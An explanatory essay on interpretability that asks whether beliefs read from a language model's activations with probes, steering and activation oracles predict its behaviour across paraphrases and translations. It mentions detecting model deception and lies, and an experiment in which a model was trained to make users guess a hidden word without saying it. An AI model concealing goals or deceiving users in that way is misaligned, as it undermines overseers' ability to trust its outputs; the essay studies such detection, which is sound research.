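# Do beliefs attributed to a model's internals predict its behaviour across different encodings?

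## What does it mean to say that a model's activations contain a belief?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks and how it produces their behaviour. Some of this work involves belief attribution, in which a researcher gives a language model a statement, records its activations (the numbers it computes while processing the statement), and infers from them that the model takes the statement to be true. People also attribute beliefs to one another, but they rely on speech and action rather than internal measurements.

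Researchers have systematically looked for information in activations for about a decade. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a boom between 2016 and 2019, when researchers searched network layers for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, and found a great deal. They add that the field still needs to think carefully about what the mere presence of information proves. This question matters more for belief than for sentence length, because deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming are all defined in terms of what a model believes and intends. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that these categories are useful only if descriptions of a model's beliefs predict its actions.

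### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on teaching interpretability to non-experts. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one token draw on the vectors at earlier tokens, never later ones. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both parts add to the vector instead of replacing it, so that, in a simplified form of the equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

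hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the vector at some token after layer l, aₗ is what attention contributed at that layer and fₗ is what the feed-forward network contributed. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

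The weights are the numbers that determine how all these steps transform their input. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text, and further rounds on sample conversations and human ratings turn the result into a chatbot (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The weights don't change in ordinary use. Activations exist only while the model processes an input, and a different input produces different ones. Since a single run uses only the weights and the prompt, anything the model learned about Paris before the prompt must be stored in the weights, while its interpretation of a particular sentence about Paris must show up in the activations.

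This matches an old distinction in the philosophy of mind between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and that belief is dispositional because it is inactive but ready for use. Someone who is just now judging that France has won more medals than Australia has an occurrent attitude. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) places occurrent attitudes in a neural network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Strictly, then, activations can contain only an occurrent belief, which Chalmers would prefer to call a judgement. A reading taken from them bears on a dispositional belief only indirectly, by showing what the weights produce on one input. Consistent readings across a thousand inputs make a good case for a dispositional belief, but they still cover only a sample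 of the possible inputs.

Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. A list of active concepts is not enough for this, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The explanation also has to identify whether the system believes the proposition, has it as a goal or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, an entry might record a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins.

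We can ask whether attributing a belief to a language model predicts anything without settling whether the model has a mind. Belief in the undemanding sense that Chalmers calls "generalized" is enough. On his account, even a thermostat has generalized attitudes, because it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to read one property, such as truth, from another model's activations. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. At 0, the probe separates true statements from false ones perfectly but ranks them in reverse order.

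A high AUC shows that information about truth is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs. Chalmers describes a case in which researchers amplified the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to talk about the bridge constantly.

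In patching, researchers replace some activations with ones recorded from another input or another model. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with three runs. In the first, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads the model to answer "Paris", and the researcher records the activations. In the second, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer in this context; if it still answers "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts lies elsewhere. Patching and steering are closely related. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) notes that the interventions researchers use to test causes resemble those they use to steer, and differ mainly in the added claim to know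 what the altered activations mean.

### One content, several encodings

The sentences "Paris is in France", "Paris lies within France" and "Paris est en France" all express the same content. Philosophers usually say that sentences with the same meaning express one proposition; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss". The wording is one level of encoding, and the network's activations are another. The English and French sentences might produce similar activations or ones with little in common, and their shared meaning doesn't determine which.

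A network's weights could also store the same belief in different ways. One network could hold the belief that Paris is in France explicitly, as a direct link from Paris to France. Another could hold it implicitly, by storing that Paris is the French capital and that capitals lie in their own countries, and working out the rest on demand. In the same way, a person who knows there are eight planets believes there are fewer than eleven without having stored that fact separately. A single system might also keep several copies of a belief. The encyclopedia entry *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes theories of human memory on which one belief is stored in several separate fragments, so that one copy can change while the others stay the same.

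There is some evidence that language models are this untidy. Chalmers reviews work in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model completed sentences accordingly and even advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not bring up the Eiffel Tower, and the model handled "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately. Chalmers takes this to mean that the editing method had not found a robust representation of the proposition. That is a fair conclusion about this method, but a better one might have found something more unified.

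Philosophers disagree about when two beliefs have the same content, which makes it harder to hold content fixed. Some count two beliefs as the same whenever they would be true in exactly the same possible circumstances. This makes the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 identical to the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1, a result few philosophers are happy with. Holists think the content of a belief depends on the beliefs around it, so two believers rarely share exactly the same one. Neither problem matters much for a simple geographical fact that is paraphrased or translated, though holism matters more when comparing two models that differ in many other ways.

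We can test a belief attribution by keeping the content fixed, changing the encoding, and checking whether the attribution still predicts behaviour. Suppose a probe, applied to an English sentence, indicates that a model believes Paris is in France. We would expect the model to say so when asked, to reject the claim that Paris is in Belgium, and to plan a rail journey accordingly. Now switch to French. If the probe's output flips but the model behaves as before, the probe was tied to English. If the output stays the same but the behaviour changes, the attribution no longer predicts what the model does. If both change together, the attribution still predicts behaviour, but the model judges one way in English and another in French. Chalmers likens such cases to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief on the matter.

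### Three accounts of belief

There is no generally accepted theory of belief, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is itself controversial. Many philosophers start from functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of its typical causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of. The usual comparison is a hard drive, which can use magnetic tape or lasers so long as it stores and returns data. If functionalism is right, one belief can in principle have many encodings. Accounts that start from functionalism disagree about how much a system's internal structure still matters.

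**Representationalism** holds that to believe something is to have an inner state with that content, playing the right role in reasoning and action. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) calls it probably the dominant view, while favouring a rival. A representationalist will want to see the state. Millière and Buckner set two conditions, which in practice call for a probe and an intervention: the activations must carry the information, and the model must use it. Their worked case is grammar. A probe reads from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural; if erasing that information makes the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was relying on it. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. So when the model mistakenly picks a plural verb, the probe should read "plural", and pushing the activations towards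 "singular" should correct the verb. (Whether the inner state must take the same form every time is a point on which representationalists can disagree.)

On a stricter view, proposed in *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The paper notes that a dictionary carries information about the world and tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, yet neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. A model trained only to predict text arguably has no beliefs in this sense, since a false picture of the world would not be a defect if it helped with prediction. Later training that rewards truthful answers could make falsehood a defect. On this argument, the same activation pattern might count as a belief in a chatbot but not in the base model it was trained from.

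**Dispositionalism** identifies a belief with a pattern of things the believer is disposed to do. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's formulation, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true. The evidence for a belief is behaviour in many circumstances, such as agreeing with the statement, drawing conclusions from it and relying on it in plans. Activations matter only insofar as they underlie this pattern. The standard difficulty is that people with the same belief act differently if they want different things. For example, someone who expects rain but enjoys getting wet leaves the umbrella at home. This difficulty is acute for language models because it is unclear what, if anything, they want.

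**Interpretationism** also looks to behaviour. On this view, a system believes something if crediting it with that belief, along with suitable desires, is a good way for an observer to predict what it does. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, accepted that a sufficiently complicated chess machine would have beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply this view to language models and suggest that an explicit inner representation might be enough for belief but is not necessary. The evidence for a belief is predictive success, preferably success that a simpler description of the system would not have delivered. Two different sets of beliefs and desires may predict equally well, and then there may be no fact about which set the system has. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* likewise judges attributions by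 prediction alone and leaves open whether any particular internal state must underlie them.

### The model's beliefs and a character's

To continue a story in which Marie is certain that Paris is in Belgium, a model has to keep track of what Marie thinks. Its activations may well carry the content "Paris is in Belgium" while it writes her lines, but that belief is Marie's. The model itself may believe something different, that Marie believes Paris is in Belgium. Hofweber and colleagues note that a model might learn its training text by building a picture of the world and of the people who write about it. Finding a content in the activations with a probe therefore doesn't establish whose belief it is.

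The natural check is whether the content still guides the model when Marie is no longer involved, for instance when a user asks for directions. Smith and colleagues observe that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a part, and that it can be hard to tell whether a prompt has changed what the model believes, started a role, or given the model a reason to mislead. A model that only talks has no separate actions to compare with its words, so models that act, such as coding agents, give an observer more evidence. The helpful, honest assistant that answers by default is also a persona, so defining the model's own belief as whatever it relies on when nobody has asked it to play a role does not exclude personas.

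## How is a belief read out of activations?

Most belief attributions start from statements whose truth is already known. A researcher trains a probe on the activations these statements produce and then applies it to new ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect statements, about half of them true and half false.
2. Choose a layer and a token at which to take the reading.
3. Run the model on each statement and save the activation at that place.
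4. Fit the probe to part of the saved activations, often 80%.
5. Use the probe to classify the remaining statements, and count how many it gets right.

### Choosing the statements, the token and the layer

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false version for each city. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, a probe could have scored well just by associating "China" with true statements. They also kept to facts the models were very likely to know. The labels record what is true, so they can stand in for a model's beliefs only where the model has its facts right.

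Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which token to read. They gave Llama-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, two city statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run in which the city was Toronto, which makes the statement true. The verdict moved towards TRUE when they replaced activations at the city's name, the statement's last word, its full stop or the very end of the prompt. They concluded that the model gathers information about the whole statement at its last word and full stop, and they took their readings at the full stop. This choice suits some models better than others, because in the 70B version of Llama-2 they saw the same pattern for cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

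*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covered. A common way to choose the layer, used in *LUMOS* (2026), is to try them all and keep the one with the highest AUC on a separate development set. The separate set matters because the best of several dozen layers will look good partly by luck. In a transfer test, where a researcher fits a probe under one encoding and applies it unchanged under another, the layer should likewise be chosen without using the second encoding. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) picks the layer using the original statements and keeps it for the altered versions.

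### Two ways to fit the probe

Logistic regression turns an activation x into a probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is the truth direction, a list of weights as long as the activation, and b is a constant. To get θ·x, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. With yᵢ = 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the fitting procedure looks for the θ and b that minimise

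−Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

This sum grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong.

The difference-of-means method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, needs no optimisation:

θ = (mean activation of the true statements) − (mean activation of the false statements)

A new statement's score is θ·(x − m), where m is the mean of all the training activations. A positive score counts as true.

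This invented example uses activations with two numbers each. Real activations contain thousands, but the arithmetic is the same. The first four statements are for training and the fifth is new.

| Statement | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic-regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 3) | 9 | 1 |
| Tallinn is in Estonia | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Belgium | (1, 2) | −1 | −1 |
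| Tallinn is in Portugal | (−1, 0) | −9 | −1 |
| New York is in Spain | (2, 3) | 3 | −1 |

The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (0, 1), so the difference-of-means direction is (3, 1). All four statements average (1.5, 1.5). The New York statement is (0.5, 1.5) away from that point, so it scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 3. Since σ(3) is about 0.95, the model believes fairly confidently, according to the probe, that New York is in Spain.

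Logistic regression instead labels the New York statement false. When a straight line can separate the two classes perfectly, the fitted direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that is (1, −1), on which the New York statement scores 2 − 3 = −1. The two methods differ because each Paris statement lies (2, 2) from the Tallinn statement with the same truth value, as if the fame of a city shifted the activations too. That shift is at right angles to (1, −1) and so doesn't change the score on it, but it raises the score on (3, 1), which moves statements about very famous cities towards "true".

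Logistic regression gives the better reading here, but the difference of means, (3, 1), is better for steering. Adding it to the average false activation gives exactly the average true one, and no multiple of the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), does that. Marks and Tegmark found a similar contrast in Llama-2-13B. They fitted both directions on statements about cities and added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. The difference of means moved the model's verdict 77% of the way to its usual verdict on true statements, compared with 13% for logistic regression, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 55%, respectively.

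*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) includes another classifier, a linear support vector machine, which directly maximises the gap between the two classes. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, this method and logistic regression were the most accurate, the difference of means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse.

### The early probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that needed no labels, since people may not know the right answers to the questions they most want to ask. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-no question they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text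 and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, to remove the trace of the word itself. Then they fitted a probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe trained on this term alone could output 0.5 for everything, so the right-hand term penalises the smaller probability, pushing it towards zero. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, while a pair at 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.0025. The probe's final output for a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

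Across ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. Much of the interest in the method comes from a further test, in which Burns and colleagues put a string of wrong answers in front of each question. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall.

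The loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so something else has to determine which is which. Burns and colleagues chose the labelling that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so the score could never fall below 50%. The loss also doesn't refer to truth, so any property that reliably differs between the two texts of a pair can satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that once the method has removed the Yes/No difference, the most prominent remaining difference need not be knowledge.

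Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to training with labels and used a small neural network as the probe. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b, two open-weight models. To check for memorisation, they shuffled the labels at random. The probe then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, against 86.4% with the real labels. The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, a test closer to how people would want to use it. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% depending on the layer, and reached at most 71% after they raised the threshold for calling a sentence true.

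Marks and Tegmark then tested whether such probes detect truth or only how probable a text is. They trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely final words in text that stated no facts. This probe was good at telling true from false Spanish translations, where the true statements are also the probable ones, but it did worse than chance on some datasets where the true statements are mostly improbable. Their truth probes therefore draw on more than probability, at least in the Llama-2 models they studied.

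### Many datasets, and a third answer

A probe that works on one dataset of statements may have learned a quirk of that dataset. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54% on eight other datasets.

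They then trained probes on 41 datasets together and tested them on the same eight, which covered kinds of task absent from the training data. They wanted to find one "truthfulness hyperplane", a flat boundary at right angles to the truth direction, that would work everywhere. For Llama-2-7b-chat, logistic regression reached 69% accuracy and the difference of means reached 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model whether the answer was correct. For Mistral-7b, the difference of means reached 77%. The variety of the training data mattered much more than its volume, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

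Liu and colleagues take this as support for a shared boundary, which seems right, but the shared part is limited. When they added training data from the eight test datasets, the logistic-regression probe for Llama-2-7b-chat rose to 79%, so much of what separates right from wrong answers in those datasets is specific to them.

All these probes must classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may represent a statement as neither. They also reject the common assumptions that the labels match what the model has learned and that the signal always sits at the last token. Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. For the third class, they invented names that no model could have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

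The method treats a sentence as a bag of token activations and learns which tokens help show whether the sentence is true, false or neither. It fits one direction for each of these three labels, separating that label from the other two, and combines the directions' scores into three probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to turn the scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. A set with two or three answers indicates uncertainty.

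In 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The three-way probe did better and transferred better between topics. Its "true" and "false" directions were far from exact opposites, scoring 1.93 on a measure that would be 1 if they lay on a single line and 2 if they were fully independent.

This is good evidence that forcing a two-way answer distorts the reading. It is weaker evidence about how models represent ignorance, because a probe could recognise the invented statements by their odd names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say these stand-ins need further validation. The names may also help explain the 1.93, since the "true" and "false" directions each had to exclude the invented statements.

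### Readings in words

Some methods don't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as finding many directions such that each activation is a combination of just a few of them. Someone still has to work out what each direction stands for, usually from the texts that activate it. The result is only a list of active concepts, which Chalmers considers too little for attributing a belief. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a version of the technique that averages over turns of a conversation.

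Newer decoders give their results in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model receives another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. One demonstration used a model trained to make the user guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the goal and the word from that model's activations. A researcher could use the same method to ask whether the model takes a statement to be true.

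An activation oracle's answers depend on how it was trained. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines question-and-answer conversations about activations, yes-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after an activation. The paper criticizes the conversations and the prediction task, and proposes changes that include better conversations and using activations from several layers and tokens at once.

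Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use no human labels in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training favours descriptions from which the second network can rebuild the activation accurately.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that over training, descriptions of activations become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more details that the context doesn't support. Chen's alternative measures how well a description narrows down the range of possible activations. It kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details. These details are a serious problem for belief attribution because readers can't tell from a fluent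 sentence about what the model thinks whether the activation supports it. A decoder that is itself a language model may also supply the fact from its own knowledge rather than from the activation.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score doesn't establish that the model uses the information, or that the probe tracks truth rather than something closely related to it. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because their statements are so simple, their probes might equally be tracking what is commonly believed. A probe's probabilities can also be ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that an output of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe is poor.

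The wording alone may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a "floor": the accuracy of a classifier that sees only short runs of words and letters from the statements, with no language model involved. Garg reads a probe's score as a share of the room above the floor:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score possible given the full input. Garg sets it to 1 for truth probes. A better text classifier could raise the floor, so the result is approximate.

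For most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the floor is close to chance. But it is 0.99 for statements that one number is larger than another, and 0.97 for statements that one is smaller. The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so "larger than ninety-…" is nearly always false, and a classifier can exploit that without comparing the two numbers. A high probe score within those two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a belief.

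Transfer between datasets is a harder test. The table shows Garg's floors beside the published results for difference-of-means probes on Llama-2. All figures are accuracies (the share of statements classified correctly), and guessing gives 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
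| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top row is impressive because the probes cover 94% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, even though the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. The bottom row keeps the same subject and sentence pattern and changes only one word, yet the 13B probe gets 93% of the statements wrong and the 70B probe barely beats guessing.

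An accuracy of 0.07 means that the probe separates true from false very well, but with the labels reversed. The probe may be detecting the wording, since the text classifier fails in the same way. But a direction for "the first number is the bigger one" would produce the same pattern, and the model could only have that direction if it compared the numbers. Either property goes with truth in "larger than" statements and with falsehood in "smaller than" statements. When the training data contain both kinds of statement, the property's contributions to the difference of means largely cancel, and what remains is closer to whatever true statements have in common. That would explain how number comparisons can yield a direction that works for Spanish.

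## What would show that the reading predicts behaviour?

To link a reading to behaviour, researchers have to compare it with the model's own answers and choices, because a probe's score on labelled statements doesn't show what the model will do. They can make this comparison in three ways, each more demanding than the last.

### Three tests of rising strength

The least demanding test is whether the reading matches the model's answer to the same question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports such a test, using multiple-choice exam questions, on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. A probe that can weigh activations from many tokens predicted the model's final answer 88% of the time, so the activations did contain the answer. A linear probe, the most common kind, predicted it only 32% of the time, barely above the 28% for a probe trained on random labels.

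A probe can pass this test without detecting a belief. When a model writing Marie's lines is about to say "Belgium", the probe might only pick up the coming word. Asking the model would also have been easier. People who worry about deception care most about cases where the model's answer differs from its belief. But if the probe's reading doesn't match the answer, the model could be lying or the probe could be wrong, and this test can't show which.

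A better test is whether the reading predicts actions that were not used to fit it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, although their reading came from the model's output probabilities, not from a probe. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen answer, as a measure of its confidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and its chance of declining fell by about 12 percentage points for each extra 0.1 of confidence in the first round.

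Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how well retrieved reference texts matched it. It still left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit. A reading can also predict an action without helping to cause it. For example, an unfamiliar name in the question might lower the model's confidence and separately prompt it to decline. Kumaran and colleagues ruled out several such explanations, but others are always possible.

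The most demanding test is to change the represented belief and see whether the model's actions change as the new belief would require. Kumaran and colleagues ran a version of this test on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They calculated the difference between the model's mean activations on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it wasn't, then used that difference to steer the model on 500 new questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

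That is a large effect, but it's less clear what they steered. They picked the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the vector may partly carry a plain tendency to choose or avoid the fifth option. A follow-up analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But its measure of confidence includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the outcome itself, so the split deserves less weight than the overall effect.

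A belief about one particular matter allows a sharper prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain to stay dry. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend the newspaper, which gives at least some cover. If it recommends the apple or produces gibberish, the push has probably damaged the model rather than changed its belief. Recommending the newspaper would still not be conclusive, because the choice also depends on the model's goals and the intervention might fail with a different wording.

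### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief. All four come in degrees.

Accuracy means that the readings should mostly be right on questions where we can expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting an unknown language, where the interpreter starts by assuming that speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But researchers need settled facts to measure accuracy, and the truth of such facts correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were selected for accuracy alone, failed once the sentences included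 negations.

Coherence means that the readings fit together. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" should give about 0.9 to any paraphrase and about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France". Its scores should also be coherent for compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A researcher can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Coherence alone is too weak a test because too many properties pass it, which is also the weakness of Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the property "believed by most Westerners".

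Uniformity means that one decoding scheme should work across subjects. If the truth direction points one way for cities and the opposite way for plants, those are two schemes. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic because they want readings on questions that nobody has the answer to. Some philosophers would deny that a belief needs uniformity at all. Uniformity also isn't enough to identify belief, since a direction for "commonly accepted" might be just as uniform as one for "true".

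The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, when it produces its output. This is the hardest criterion to check because we don't know enough about what else affects the output. The same belief can lead to opposite behaviour, since more true beliefs would help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one mislead them. Use alone is also too broad a criterion, because it would count the grammatical number of a subject, which a model uses to choose its verb, as a belief.

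Only the last criterion concerns behaviour, but the other three matter for prediction because they narrow down what the model might be using. If a steering vector changes the model's choices and the same direction also tracks truth through paraphrases and across subjects, a change in belief becomes a much better explanation than a change in the model's tendency to output the word *true*.

Herrmann and Levinstein build partly on Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which gives three criteria for when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The use criterion is fairly easy to test for grammar, where editing the subject's number should change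 the verb, but belief has no such fixed consequence. Herrmann and Levinstein keep the first two criteria, calling them accuracy and use, but consider misrepresentation redundant because anything that represents a claim as true could do so wrongly.

Harding ties each representation to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes attributions less general and so less explanatory. The objection is especially strong for belief. If a researcher has shown that a model uses a belief about Paris to answer a quiz, they still have to test the prediction that it uses the same belief to plan a rail journey.

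In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on the main vector that runs up through the layers and on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate across models. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that stayed consistent between subjects, as Liu and colleagues also found when they trained on 41 datasets. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on undemanding functionalist accounts.

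This is the most direct support so far for belief-like representations. However, the result was moderate for coherence, which matters most for changes of encoding because it requires different phrasings of the same content to get the same reading. Showing that behaviour changes reliably is also weaker evidence than showing that it changes in the particular way the belief requires.

### Is there a stable belief to predict from?

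Even a perfect probe would fail to predict a model's actions if those actions had no common pattern. For example, if a model puts the probability of an event at 60% but turns down a bet that pays two to one on it, we might doubt that a single degree of belief lies behind both responses. Researchers can test for a common pattern without examining the model's internals, by inferring a behavioural belief from some of its outputs and using it to predict the others.

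Wilder points out in the blog post *do llms have beliefs* that a system can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs. We could also explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the system. The attribution is informative only if there is some standard for how a believer ought to act.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder take their standard from decision theory. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. Each medical case was a patient profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Each Werewolf case was a transcript of a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was one player's role. Each social science case described an experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

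For every case they asked for 16 outputs, each with its own prompt. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The remaining 12 came in three framings, with four versions of each:

- act if the probability is at least some stated threshold;
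- accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't;
- decide, given that a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm.

The three framings are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. The bet is worth p × r − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). In the cost framing, not screening has an expected cost of p × r and screening has an expected cost of 1 − p, so screening is better when p is above the same threshold. The table shows the calculation for p = 0.25.

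| | r = 4 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 1/(r + 1) | 20%, so act | 33.3%, so don't act |
| Average value of the bet | 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = +0.25, so accept | 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 = −0.25, so decline |
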